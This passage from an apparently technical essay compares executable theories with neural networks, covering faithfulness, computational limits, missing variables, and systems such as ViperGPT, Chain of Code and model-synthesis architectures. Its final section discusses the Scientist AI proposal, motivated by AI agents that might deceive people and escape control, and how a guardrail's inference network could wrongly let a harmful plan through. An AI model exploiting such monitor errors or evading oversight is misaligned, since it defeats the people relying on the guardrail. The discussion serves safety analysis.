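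Even when the theory is fixed, something still has to translate the user's words into a formal query, and a language model could enter the wrong price as an input to sets_left. But there are only five numbers to check, and all should appear in the question. A system with several stored theories also needs a fixed rule for combining or choosing among them. If two theories disagree and the network picks one after reading the query, it has in effect picked the answer. A weighted average with weights fixed beforehand avoids this.

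### How far inspection can find the faults

Defenders of executable theories can reply that all these faults are in a text that anyone can inspect and test. A hard-coded answer is a line of code that someone can find, delete and replace, whereas the causes of a network's answer may be spread across billions of weights. The experiments partly support this reply, since simple software found the lookup tables and comparing two files revealed GPT-5's extra axioms.

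The mistranslations are evidence against it. The problem about Max's design was short enough to read in a minute, and the judge still missed the mistake. Running the program more often would not have helped, because the program ran as written. The mistake was in how the program translated the question, and finding it requires someone who understands both.

Large programs are harder to read and test. By the arithmetic used for the missing chess rule, 3,000 random tests without a failure still allow an error rate of up to about 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million queries. That limit applies only if later queries resemble the tests. A line that changes the output on one particular date would probably pass the tests. A careful reader would find that line in a program of 50 lines, but might miss it in one of 500,000.

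A single prediction is easier to examine than the whole program. An interpreter can record which lines ran and which values they used, and this record may be short even when the program is enormous. Someone who disputes a prediction can examine the lines that produced it and ignore the rest. But the record doesn't cover predictions that nobody disputes, or show what the program would do in new circumstances.

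Other AI systems could read programs that are too long for people. Their reports would be ordinary language-model output, with no guarantee of faithfulness, but some of their claims would be easy to check by running the program. If a reviewer reports that the hospital program keeps a healthy patient aged 71, anyone can test this by entering that age. But running the program once can't confirm a report that it has no faults, which is the report people would most want to rely on for a large program.

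## What cannot be written or run as a program

Some hypotheses can't be written as programs because the formal language can't express them. Others can be written, but no computer can work out their predictions in a reasonable time. There is a tradeoff between these two limits, because the more a language can express, the less anyone can guarantee about how long its programs will run.

### What five kinds of language can do

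A plain program in Datalog, the language of the pear example, refers to a finite list of things and can't create new ones, so the interpreter eventually has nothing left to derive and stops. This restriction also limits what a fixed set of rules can compute. *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Datalog* (Charalambidis, Nomikos and Rondogiannis, 2019) cites a classical result that if the things in the database have an order, Datalog can express exactly the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the database.

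That can still be slow. A rule with three variables over 100 people has at most a million (100³) combinations to check, but a rule with ten variables has up to 10²⁰. If the rules can vary too, the worst-case time is exponential.

Datalog programs that use numbers are not always guaranteed to stop. *The Complexity of Datalog on Linear Orders* (Grohe and Schwandtner, 2009) shows that a computer can always determine in exponential time whether a program derives anything at all if programs can only compare numbers, as the pear rule does with d > w. This holds even with infinitely many numbers. But no method works in every case once programs can step from each whole number to the next.

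PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes actions by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. A problem with n yes-or-no facts has at most 2ⁿ situations, so an exhaustive search for a plan always ends. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, according to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024). The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but as far as anyone knows, the time needed may grow exponentially.

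Suppose 50 switches are in a row, all off. You can turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. These rules fit on a page, but turning on all 50 switches takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 moves, or about a quadrillion, because the switches work like a binary counter. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024) shows that planning is PSPACE-hard even with a single action template.

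Richer planning languages aren't necessarily harder in this sense. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) proves that planning is PSPACE-complete for a family of them, from the plainest to ones with more elaborate conditions and effects. Templates make a problem shorter to write, but many planners then copy each template for every combination of objects, so a template with four slots and 100 objects becomes 100 million actions. *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025) notes that the expanded problem may not fit in memory.

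First-order logic can express statements about infinitely many things, such as "every number has a larger one". If a conclusion follows from the premises, a good theorem prover will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't follow, the prover may search forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell the two cases apart every time. A system such as LINC therefore needs a time limit, and "no proof found" may only mean that the limit was too short.

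Python and other general-purpose languages can express any computation, including ones that never finish. Universal probabilistic languages such as Church add random choices. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) shows that two questions about such programs are Π⁰₂-complete: whether a program stops with probability 1, and whether its average result equals a given fraction. Even a hypothetical device that could always tell whether an ordinary program stops could not answer either question in every case.

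Approximate answers are easier to get. Suppose a computer has followed a program's possible runs for a while. Runs with a total probability of 30% have ended in "yes", 20% have ended in "no", and the other 50% are still going. The probability of "yes" must then be between 30% and 80%. More computing can narrow this range and can't widen it, but there may be no way to know whether it will ever shrink to a single value.

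| Language | What it can state | Does execution always end? | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog (plain) | Facts and if-then rules about a finite list of things | Yes | Polynomial time for fixed rules, exponential if the rules vary |
| PDDL (without numbers) | Actions that change yes-or-no facts | Yes | PSPACE-complete once every action is spelled out |
| First-order logic | General statements, including ones about infinitely many things | Only if the conclusion follows | Undecidable |
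| General-purpose, such as Python | Any computation | No | Whether a program stops is undecidable |
| Universal probabilistic, such as Church | Any computation with random choices | No | Exact averages are Π⁰₂-complete |

These are worst cases, and planners solve many practical problems quickly. Slowness doesn't make a theory unfaithful, because the theory produces any answer that a run returns, and an unfinished run returns none. The risk is that a system will return a language model's guess when time runs out, which would be another unlabelled fallback.

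### Short theories with expensive answers

The amount of computation needed to get an answer depends on the question as well as on the theory. A few hundred lines of Python can state the rules of Go and check instantly whether a move is legal. The same rules also determine who would win with perfect play, but finding out by brute force would mean searching through an enormous number of positions. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements, though not all of them are legal.

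Quantum physics has the same problem. The basic equation fits on one line, but describing 50 particles with two possible states each can take 2⁵⁰ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, that is 18 petabytes, and each extra particle doubles the total.

In these domains the theory is available and readable, and a better algorithm or a faster computer gives better answers from it. A system can also approximate the answer, as the planner in the board-game experiments did by simulating 1,000 continuations per move. Its choices still came only from the program and the fixed search procedure. But if a neural network replaces part of the search, its weights also help determine the answer.

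Nobody knows a short program that recognizes faces, even a slow one. The same is true of the meaning of many ordinary words. A programmer could list the foods that count as fruit, but not every way of being sarcastic. A faster computer wouldn't help, because nobody has a theory for it to run. Nobody has proved that no short program exists, but the programs that work today are neural networks with millions or billions of learned numbers.

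Many environments fall between these extremes. In their survey of world models, Li and colleagues recommend code when the rules are fixed and can be written down, as in games and software tools. They recommend a language model when predicting what happens next takes common sense or knowledge of many unusual websites. They report that trained language models predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time in well-structured text games. At that rate, if errors were independent, a simulation of 70 steps would be free of errors only about half the time, while a correct program would make no errors at any length.

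### Programs that call neural networks

One response is to write the part that can be code as code, and call a neural network for the rest. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) did this for questions about pictures in *ViperGPT*. Given a photograph and the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, Codex wrote a program like this:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids    = image.find("kid")
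return len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

Codex had a description of each available function but not its code. The "find" function calls a neural network that locates objects. The network found eight muffins and two children, and Python divided eight by two to get 4.

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the division and the order of the steps. The record shows that the answer came from dividing 8 by 2, but not why the network detected eight muffins. Calling the network from a program doesn't make the network itself easier to understand.

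Some programs leave more unexplained in this way than others. To pick out a drink without alcohol, ViperGPT uses one network to name each drink and a language model to check whether that drink contains alcohol, then applies an ordinary "if". When the question is what the founder of one car brand would say to the founder of another, the program only collects the names, and a language model writes the whole answer. In the extreme case, a program could pass the user's question straight to a network and return the reply, which would explain as little as "left = 2" does.

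On GQA, a test of multi-step questions about pictures, ViperGPT scored 48.1%. BLIP-2, one of the networks it calls, scored 44.7% on its own. The best model trained specifically for GQA scored 72.1%, so in 2023 the system with a readable structure was much less accurate than one trained for the task.

Errors also accumulate. The program about the car brands has to find the cars, name two brands and name two founders before it can ask for the conversation. That makes five neural calls. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is

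0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

In the other 23% of runs, at least one of the five values in the trace is wrong, but all five look equally trustworthy. In nine out of ten faulty runs, exactly one value is wrong, and a reader may have to check all five to find it. For all five to be right 95% of the time, each call would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. A blurry photograph can cause errors in several calls at once, so the errors fall in fewer runs. Depending on how they overlap, all five calls could be right in anywhere from 75% to 95% of runs. Some errors also don't change the answer. If "find" had counted nine muffins, the program would still have returned 4, because "//" discards the remainder.

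The trace is still useful because a person can check its muffin count against the photograph. A single network that answers the whole question would produce no intermediate count.

Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact*, turn such traces into training material. They keep programs that reach the right answer, remove branches that didn't run, merge repeated steps, and have a language model rewrite the result as prose explanations, which are used to train other models. But the trained models don't run programs, so their explanations are no more guaranteed than any other chain of thought. Keeping only programs with right answers also wouldn't exclude the example with the miscounted muffins.

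### Lines that a language model simulates

ViperGPT's functions have to exist before Codex writes the program. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *Chain of Code*. Their language model may call a function that nobody has written:

```
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")
answer += 1
```

Python runs the first line. It fails on the second because `is_sarcastic` doesn't exist, so the system uses the language model to predict the program's variables after that line. The model outputs 1 for `answer`. Python then runs the third line, which gives 2.

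On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks, Chain of Code scored 84% with an OpenAI model of the time, compared with 72% for chain of thought. It scored 48% when Python had to run every line and any program that failed counted as wrong. That 36-point drop is a rough measure of what pure Python could not express in these tasks. When the language model instead simulated every line and tracked the variables, the score was 63%. On the tasks that mostly involve language, Chain of Code only matched chain of thought.

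In Chain of Code, the lines that Python runs are guaranteed to be faithful, given the values they start with. The simulated lines are less certain to be faithful than ViperGPT's calls. ViperGPT's function "find" receives only a picture and a noun, so the question can't influence its count. The model that simulates a line in Chain of Code also receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables. It could return 1 because the sentence is sarcastic, or because 2 looks like the right final answer.

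Any error, including an ordinary programming mistake, sends a line to the language model. If the program divides by zero, the model may supply a sensible number and the run will continue. A safer version would let the model simulate only functions that the program had declared in advance, give it only their inputs, and mark every value the model supplied.

### Programs built from learned operations

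The Neural Theorizer learns its operations from pictures, whereas in ViperGPT and Chain of Code, people or a language model name the operations. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, train it on unlabeled pairs of observations from before and after a change. One network takes the current state and the "after" picture and picks an operation from a small set of symbols. A second network applies that operation to the state. The two networks repeat these steps until the result is close enough to the "after" picture, and the sequence of symbols is the program.

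During training, the system chooses the program's length k by minimizing

λᵏ × (error after k steps)

where a λ above 1 penalizes length. Suppose λ is 1.2 and the errors after one, two and three steps are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.045. The scores are 0.36, 0.072 and 0.078, so the system stops at two steps. Too strong a penalty does harm, because the system then learns whole combinations, such as "left and down", as single operations that it can't take apart. In one test, 1.2 was already too strong.

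Since the first network receives the "after" picture, it could copy that picture into the program instead of describing the change. To check for this, Baek and colleagues run the program from one pair on a different "before" picture. A competing model that described each change with a list of continuous numbers failed this test because it had, in effect, stored the answer in those numbers. In one setting, it reproduced the original "after" picture 97.5% of the time but got the new one right only 0.1% of the time.

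A better competing system used one symbol for each whole change. The table shows the percentage of new pictures that each system got right in a simple world where an object moves on a grid. The training data covered a third of the possible combinations of up to three moves.

| Programs tested | One symbol per change | Neural Theorizer |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in training | 98.3 | 91.1 |
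| New combinations of up to three moves | 0.0 | 93.3 |
| Longer programs, up to eight moves | 0.0 | 84.5 |

The comparison is fair because both systems learned from the same data. The system that memorized whole changes did better on familiar changes but was useless on new ones. Its advantage on familiar changes also depended on there being few of them. When the training data covered every combination, the Neural Theorizer did better on familiar changes too, by 94.9% to 92.1%.

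Finding the program can be the hard part. In an arithmetic version of the task, the operations are multiplying by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and turning 73 into 273,750 takes six of them. The Neural Theorizer was trained on problems that needed up to three operations, with a third of the combinations included. It then solved 3.8% of problems that needed four to six. Sampling 1,024 candidate programs and taking a majority vote raised this to 52.4%, which suggests it had learned operations that it could not reliably combine on the first try.

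Results were worse on a harder test in *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026), which used coloured shapes on a grid and had eight levels of difficulty, each requiring 80% accuracy to pass. Of the systems that had to work out the operations for themselves, only the Neural Theorizer passed Level 1, and only when there was a single object. It then failed Level 2. A transformer trained on the same data to predict the picture directly failed Level 1, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51% to 64% without that training.

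In scenes with two objects, the Neural Theorizer often made the right change to the wrong object. It did so 25% of the time on single-step tasks where only one object should change. Another learner, which started with the true operations and the software to run them, passed all eight levels in the simplest mode. This suggests that discovering the operations was the main obstacle there, although choosing and combining them was still hard with three objects.

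Only the sequence of symbols together with the second network is faithful by construction, because together they produced the picture. Anyone can delete a symbol and rerun the program to see what that symbol contributed. But the symbols have no meaning apart from what the network does with them. A researcher who labels symbol 7 "rotate" is making a hypothesis about the network, and Baek and colleagues found that some learned operations don't have the same effect every time.

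### Code for the state and video for the picture

Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) divide the work differently in *Code World Model*, a system for interactive worlds such as games. (Despite its name, it is more than a code world model in the sense used so far.) Code records where everyone is and what has happened, and a video model draws the scene. In simplified notation:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

vₜ₊₁ ~ G(vₜ, sₜ₊₁)

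Here, s is the state the code keeps, a is an action, v is the visual state, and "~" means that the video model G samples its output at random. Whether a sword hits depends on the distance to the target and the sword's range, and code computes both. If a player kills a city's ruler and leaves, the code can track the struggle for succession off-screen.

Video models don't reliably follow long written descriptions of exact positions, so fixed software first draws a crude video, called a proxy, with simple shapes in the right places. The video model then turns this into a detailed scene, adding appearance and small movements based on its training.

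The ordinary updates to the state and the crude video are faithful by construction, but the final picture may be wrong. The video model could draw a sword hitting its target when the code recorded a miss, and a player who believed the picture might act on it. In the equations, v doesn't feed back into s, so a drawing error changes the code's state only if someone reacts to it.

T also includes a coding agent, which can rewrite the rules while the world is running. After the killing, it might decide that the city enters a state of emergency and add code for patrols. That code explains what the patrols do next, but the decision to add them came from a language model. To explain an event later, someone would need the version of the code that was running when it happened.

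Chen and colleagues tested a prototype with simple worlds, which the coding agent built from existing game code. They fine-tuned the video model on about 5.6 hours of gameplay, and their example videos follow the crude ones closely. They don't report how often the final picture contradicts the code, although they could count this from the code's log of hits and misses.

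## Questions for which the theory has no variable

After ten days of records, the two sensor theories together gave a 22.3% chance of failure on a wet day. Suppose a report arrives one wet morning that the maintenance crew is on strike. Neither theory has a variable for maintenance crews, so the report can't be entered and the prediction stays at 22.3%. The two programs and their weights still fully explain that number, even though it doesn't take the strike into account.

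The omission is easy to find, but only for a reader who already knows about the strike. That reader can search the programs for "crew" and see that the strike can't have affected the result, whereas a chain of thought might include a long discussion of the strike without showing whether it changed the answer.

Both theories in effect assume that

P(fails | wet, strike) = P(fails | wet)

This assumption follows from leaving the crew out of the theory; nobody chose it. If the crew worked on all ten recorded days, the records can't show what happens without the crew.

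### Closed worlds

If a railway timetable lists no train at 3:15, passengers conclude that there isn't one. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named this the closed-world assumption, under which anything that a database doesn't state or imply is false. Datalog uses this assumption, so if a program has a predicate called On_strike but no facts about it, a query about whether the crew is on strike returns false.

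First-order logic doesn't make this assumption. If neither "the crew is on strike" nor its opposite follows from the premises, the answer is "unknown". This handles a missing fact but not a missing variable, because a logical theory with no symbol for strikes can't express the question.

Some languages instead remove the restriction to a fixed list of objects. Milch, Marthi, Russell and colleagues introduced BLOG (Bayesian Logic) in 2005 for problems where the number of objects is unknown, such as working out how many aircraft produced a set of radar blips. A BLOG program gives a probability distribution for the number of objects, then distributions for their properties and for the observations they cause.

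Suppose a building has one, two or three sensors, with equal probability. Each sensor came from supplier X or supplier Y, also with equal probability. Each alarm comes from a randomly chosen sensor, and the log records only that sensor's supplier. The log lists ten alarms, all from supplier X's sensors. With one sensor, the probability of this is 1/2. With two, it is just over 1/4, because ten such alarms are very unlikely unless both sensors came from X. With three, it is about 0.13. Dividing each number by the total gives probabilities of 57%, 28% and 15% for one, two and three sensors, although no alarm identifies the sensor that produced it.

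The program still contains only sensors, suppliers and alarms. Its author could allow for any number of sensors, but the program can't be used to work out the number of crews, because the author fixed the kinds of object and their possible properties. The author could add an unknown number of unnamed "other causes" of failure. The predictions would then allow for influences such as a strike, but nothing would connect the word "strike" in the report to any of those causes.

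### Deciding what is relevant

Adding more to the theory in advance helps only if someone can tell what to add. On the morning of the strike, the news might also include a rise in the price of copper. This seems irrelevant unless thieves have started stealing cables, and even the strike may not matter if the crew visits the sensor only once a year. The relevance of one fact depends on other facts, which the theory may also lack. With 30 candidate facts, a theory could include any of 2³⁰ (about a billion) sets of them, and nobody can be sure that the list of candidates is complete.

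Philosophers and AI researchers discuss this difficulty as part of the frame problem. People usually handle it without noticing. Language models often handle it well too, because they have learned from a lot of text about what affects what. Several systems therefore let a language model choose the variables and a program do the calculation.

### When every theory on the list is wrong

A set of theories is misspecified when none of them matches the process that produces the data. The sensor theories become misspecified as soon as the strike affects the sensor.

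Suppose nobody reports the strike. Dirt builds up, and the sensor starts to fail on half of all days, wet or dry. Over the next 20 days it fails on 3 of 6 wet days and 7 of 14 dry days. The likelihoods are:

theory A: 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹

theory B: 0.3³ × 0.7³ × 0.02⁷ × 0.98⁷ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴

Theory A's likelihood is about 3,400 times higher, because theory B makes failures on dry days very improbable. Bayes' rule raises the probability of theory A from 38.6% to 99.95%, and the predicted chance of failure on a wet day falls from 22.3% to about 10%. The sensor has become much less reliable, and the true figure is now 50%, so the prediction has moved in the wrong direction while the system has become nearly certain of theory A. More data of the same kind would only increase its confidence, because Bayes' rule shifts probability to whichever theory is closest to the data, even if that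 theory fits badly.

A test of how well the best theory fits the data can reveal the problem, even though the weights can't. Under theory A, the chance of ten or more failures in 20 days is about 1 in 140,000. *RefineStat* (2025) uses a language model to generate probabilistic programs and keeps only those that pass diagnostic tests for Bayesian models, a stricter requirement than running without errors. But tests like these depend on data already collected. On the first morning of the strike, the old records still fit the theories well, and the report is the only sign that they are out of date.

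### Writing a theory for the occasion

A Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA) writes a small new theory for each situation after reading a description of it. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as an account of how people think and tests it with a working version.

Let τ be a task, A its answer and K everything the reasoner knows. Ideally, the reasoner would compute P(A|τ, K), but nobody can run a calculation over everything they know. An MSA makes two approximations:

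P(A|τ, K) ≈ P(A|τ, K′) ≈ P(A|M)

K′ is the knowledge that seems relevant, and M is a program built from it. The first approximation, K′, fails if it leaves out something important, and the second, M, fails if it misrepresents K′. The executor computes only P(A|M), so the guarantee of faithfulness covers only that computation. The mathematics puts no limit on the error in either approximation.

The tasks are short stories about sports. In one, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but strains a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull from then on. The questions are about how strong the athletes are, how hard they tried in a particular match, and who would win a new one. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, carries out the first four of five stages.

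1. **Parsing.** The model translates each observation and question into code. The injury becomes a condition such as pulled_muscle(kay, match 1). No function with this name exists yet, so for now it is only a placeholder.
2. **Background knowledge.** The model describes in English what it takes to be relevant: strength varies between athletes, effort varies between matches, injuries are rare, and an injured athlete pulls less hard in later matches.
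3. **Dependency graph.** The model lists which variables depend on which. It writes eight versions of the description and the graph together, scores them, and keeps the best.
4. **Program.** The model turns the description into a program in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, and defines the placeholders.
5. **Inference.** WebPPL runs the program by rejection sampling.

In simplified form, the core of the program for Kay's story looks like this:

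```
strength(athlete)        random, the same in every match
effort(athlete, match)   random, new in each match
injured(athlete, match)  flip(0.05)
pull(athlete, match)     strength × effort,
                         × 0.7 if injured in an earlier match
```

Only one run in 20 has Kay injured in the first match, so the sampler discards at least 19 of every 20 runs. Unexpected details like this slow the sampling, so Wong and colleagues drew 500 samples for stories that had them and 1,000 for the others.

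One program answers all eight questions about a story, so the answers are consistent. For example, a result that makes Kay look stronger also raises Kay's predicted chances in the next match.

For the sensor, an MSA could turn the report into a condition such as on_strike(crew), retrieve the facts that crews clean sensors and that dirty sensors fail more often, and include both facts in a new program. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes the MSA adding variables in the same way when it is told that a player has a stomach virus. However, Tenenbaum, one of the system's creators, calls the work "just a first demonstration".

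The new program would need a number for the strike's effect, such as a factor m that multiplies the chance of failure. With m = 1.5 the prediction for a wet day is about 33%, and with m = 2 it is about 45%. The ten recorded days include no strike, so their likelihood is the same for every value of m, and Bayes' rule leaves the language model's guess about m unchanged. The 0.7 and the 0.05 in Kay's program are also the language model's guesses. The prediction is still faithful, but no measurement supports its adjustment for the strike.

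### How closely the programs matched people

Wong and colleagues compared the MSA's answers with people's in three experiments. Each participant answered by clicking five times on a scale, usually from 0 to 100, and could spread out the clicks to show uncertainty.

| Experiment | Judges | Stories | What the story explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18 | The main factors and how they combine |
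| 2 | 80 | 18 | The main factors only |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | The main factors, plus a new detail that another person had made up |

For each story, the MSA simulated ten judges, each with its own program. The same Llama model also answered without a program, either directly or after a chain of thought. Wong and colleagues compared average answers using R², which is 1 when two sets of answers are perfectly correlated. They also measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of answers into the other.

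The MSA's averages generally agreed with people's about as well as the averages of two random halves of the judges agreed with each other. Its distributions were about as close to people's as people's were to one another. In the first two experiments, it matched people better than either Llama baseline did on canoe racing, but about as well as the baselines on biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting. Its lead was largest in Experiment 3, where the new details required new variables. A later version of the study, *Modeling Open World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, reports that the MSA outperformed the language model alone in every experiment.

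The baselines seem to have given too much weight to surprising results. In one canoe-racing story, an athlete's teams usually beat a rival's but lost once. People still considered the rival weaker than average. Llama, with or without a chain of thought, rated the rival as particularly strong and predicted a win for the rival's team. In the MSA's programs, one bad day for the stronger athlete can explain the loss.

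Experiment 3 is the closest to the strike, but it tested only part of the relevance problem. Twenty people wrote 81 comments meant to change a forecast, and the researchers kept nine. They dropped comments from anyone whose own forecast had not moved in the intended direction, so only details that people had found relevant remained. A system that treated every piece of news as important would therefore not have been penalized. The researchers also preferred details about a single athlete to general facts such as rain, although the general facts would have been more like a strike.

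The MSA could not handle statements about time, such as an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers added an example to its prompt. Wong and colleagues found that it could rearrange the building blocks in its examples but had trouble producing new ones.

All three experiments measure agreement with people, not accuracy about the world. The races never took place, so there was no true winner to predict. If most people overestimate the effect of an energy drink, a program that overestimates it by the same amount gets the best score.

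The MSA also accepts the first program that runs and returns an answer, even if the program doesn't match the language model's own description. In one story, Quinn is new to canoe racing. The language model wrote that inexperienced racers put in less effort and are "probably less strong", but the published excerpt of the accepted program defines an inexperienced racer as someone whose effort and strength are both below fixed thresholds. Given that Quinn is inexperienced, the sampler discards every run in which Quinn is strong, so the program treats as certain what the description called probable.

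Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to answer such questions better on their own and to write better programs. They do not predict which improvement would be larger.

### Five responses to a missing variable

Writing a new program is one of five things a system can do when its theory has no variable for something in the question.

| Response | Faithfulness | Coverage | Consistency between answers |
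|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the theory | Kept | Grows one variable at a time | Kept, except with answers given before the change |
| Reserve probability for "none of these" | Kept, but the reserve explains nothing | Allows for any influence without identifying it | Kept if every question uses the same reserve |
| Write a new program | Kept for each answer | Whatever the language model can express in code | Kept within a program, but not between programs |
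| Hand over to a neural predictor | Lost | Any question in words | Not guaranteed |
| Abstain | Kept | Shrinks | Kept |

**Enlarging the theory** would mean permanently adding the strike and its effect m to both sensor programs. Every later question would then use the same m, and an estimate based on records from strike days would gradually replace the initial guess. The old prediction of 22.3% would remain valid only for days without a strike. However, someone has to notice and add each missing variable, and each addition can slow inference.

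**Reserving probability** means giving some weight, r, to the possibility that every theory on the list is wrong. This possibility has no program, so it makes no prediction, and the system can only give a range:

22.3% × (1 − r) to 22.3% × (1 − r) + r

With r = 20%, the range is 17.8% to 37.8%. The report of the strike changes this range only if someone decides that the report is a reason to raise r, which is again a judgement about relevance.

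Bayes' rule can't update the reserve either, because the reserve has no program and therefore no likelihood. One solution is to give it a crude placeholder program that predicts a 50% chance of failure every day. If the placeholder had held 1% of the weight before the unreported strike, it would have held 99.9% after the 20 days of frequent failures. That would be a clear warning that theories A and B no longer work. The placeholder would not identify the cause, and its 50% prediction would be right only by luck.

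**Writing a new program** covers far more situations, but two programs can contradict each other. Suppose one program, written for tomorrow, gives a 33% chance that the sensor will fail. Another, written for the coming week, assumes that the strike has no effect and gives a 30% chance of at least one failure. Tomorrow is part of the coming week, so the two numbers can't both be right, even though each has a faithful explanation. The language model also reads the question before it writes the program, so it can adjust the theory to produce a particular answer. The MSA limits both problems by using one program for all eight questions about a story, but it writes another for the next story.

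In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke has a language model write many programs for the same problem, runs approximate inference on each, and takes a weighted average of the results. This makes the answer less dependent on any one odd program. Averaging can't correct an omission that all the programs share, and programs written by the same language model may well share some. The MSA's ten programs per story, for example, varied less than people's answers did.

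**Handing the question to a neural predictor** gives the widest coverage, because a language model accepts any sentence as input, including one about a strike. But Li and colleagues note in their survey that descriptions in ordinary language do little to enforce consistency. There is also no program to explain an answer that a network computes.

One way to reduce the loss is to train the network on answers that programs produced. This is a form of amortized inference, in which a network learns to approximate the results of inference so that nobody has to run it each time. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with programs similar to the MSA's. A language model invented 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and everyday matters, with 59,633 questions, and wrote a program for each scenario.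 Inference then gave a probability for each answer from 0 to 100. Training minimized

L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and qₖ is the network's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are the same, so the network learns the program's uncertainty as well as its best guess.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. The models' average answers became much closer to the programs' answers, even for patterns of wins and losses that were not in the training data. The answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, were further from the programs' than Llama's were before training. But a language model wrote the programs, and Gemini may sometimes have disagreed with them for good reasons. The trained models also improved on existing tests of estimation and calibration, which is better evidence.

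Those tests measured the networks rather than the programs. A direct test of the programs would score their forecasts against real events, but the races and scenarios in these two studies were invented.

The trained networks also became more consistent. One test used eight versions of a story in which the results gradually made a player named Jamal look stronger. The trained Llama's estimates of his strength kept rising to the end, while the original model's levelled off more. But this consistency is a learned tendency and could fail on another story.

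A system can pass only part of a question to a language model. Lew, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, put calls to a language model inside probabilistic programs. On two open-ended reasoning tasks, these programs matched the distribution of people's answers better than the language models did alone. In the sensor program, such a call could supply m, but the program would not explain that value, just as ViperGPT's program did not explain its muffin count.

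**Abstaining** keeps every answer faithful by giving fewer answers, but it is hard to know when to abstain. Fixed software could refuse to answer whenever a report contains a word that the theory lacks, but it would then also refuse when the crew gets new uniforms. If a language model decides which reports matter, it can't change the number that the programs give, but it does control whether they give one. When the system abstains, someone still has to choose whether to rely on the sensor that day, and will have to guess the effect of the strike, probably without writing the guess down.

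## How far two safety proposals rely on executable theories

The proposal for Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, also involves training a neural network to reproduce the answers that theories imply. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) because they fear that highly capable AI agents could deceive people and escape their control. A Scientist AI would only answer questions. One of its main uses would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

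### Theories in one network, answers from another

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model is a neural network that proposes causal theories, ideally each in proportion to its probability given its length and how well it fits the data. The inference machine answers questions. The ideal answer is the posterior predictive, the weighted average that gave 22.3% for the sensor. If fixed software computed that average by running the theories, the answers would be guaranteed to be faithful to them, but Scientist AI uses a second neural network to estimate it.

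Bengio and colleagues chose a network because a question rarely mentions everything that matters to its answer. In their example, a theory may state directly how likely grass is to be wet when it rains, but inferring rain from wet grass is harder because snow, sleet or a sprinkler could also be responsible. Exact inference would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of such causes, for each theory and each question.

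Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the full count, but Bengio and colleagues consider it too slow and inaccurate, partly because a sampler can get stuck in one group of theories. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. The world model generates imaginary cases, and training adjusts the inference machine, a neural network, until its answers about those cases match what the theories imply. Answering a new question then takes little computation. The network may also apply patterns from cases it has seen to cases it hasn't.

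Go shows the difference between the two parts. Its rules are short, but perfect play is out of reach. AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human players, used large neural networks that learned from games generated with those rules. Anyone can read the rules, but they don't explain why AlphaGo preferred one legal move to another.

Bengio and colleagues accept the same limitation for Scientist AI. They expect its theories to be readable, but write that the answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the system to a physicist who knows the laws of flowing water but still relies on intuition about water in daily life. A user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but a network would generate those too.

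### When the network and the theories disagree

Suppose the world model contains the two sensor theories with the right weights, which imply a 22.3% chance of failure on a wet day, but the inference machine returns 5%. The word "wet" may have had no effect on the network's output, since the theories imply about 5.1% for a dry day (0.386 × 0.1 + 0.614 × 0.02).

Someone who inspected the theories would find nothing wrong with them. A guardrail might block any plan that depends on the sensor when the chance of failure is above 10%. If it used the network's answer, it would let through a plan that it would have blocked if it had used the stated theories.

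With two theories, anyone can find this error by exact inference. Simulation can do the same for somewhat larger problems. With 1,000 accepted samples, an answer of 5% would be about 13 standard errors below the estimate. But both checks become impractical on the large problems the network is meant to handle. Developers can measure its errors on easier questions, but they would have to assume its errors on the hard ones are similar.

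Some errors can be detected without running the theories. If the network gives a 5% chance of failure on a wet day, 5% on a dry day and 10% on a day whose weather is unknown, at least one answer is wrong, because the chance for unknown weather must lie between the other two. A network could still pass every test of this kind and give wrong answers throughout.

### What more computing power promises

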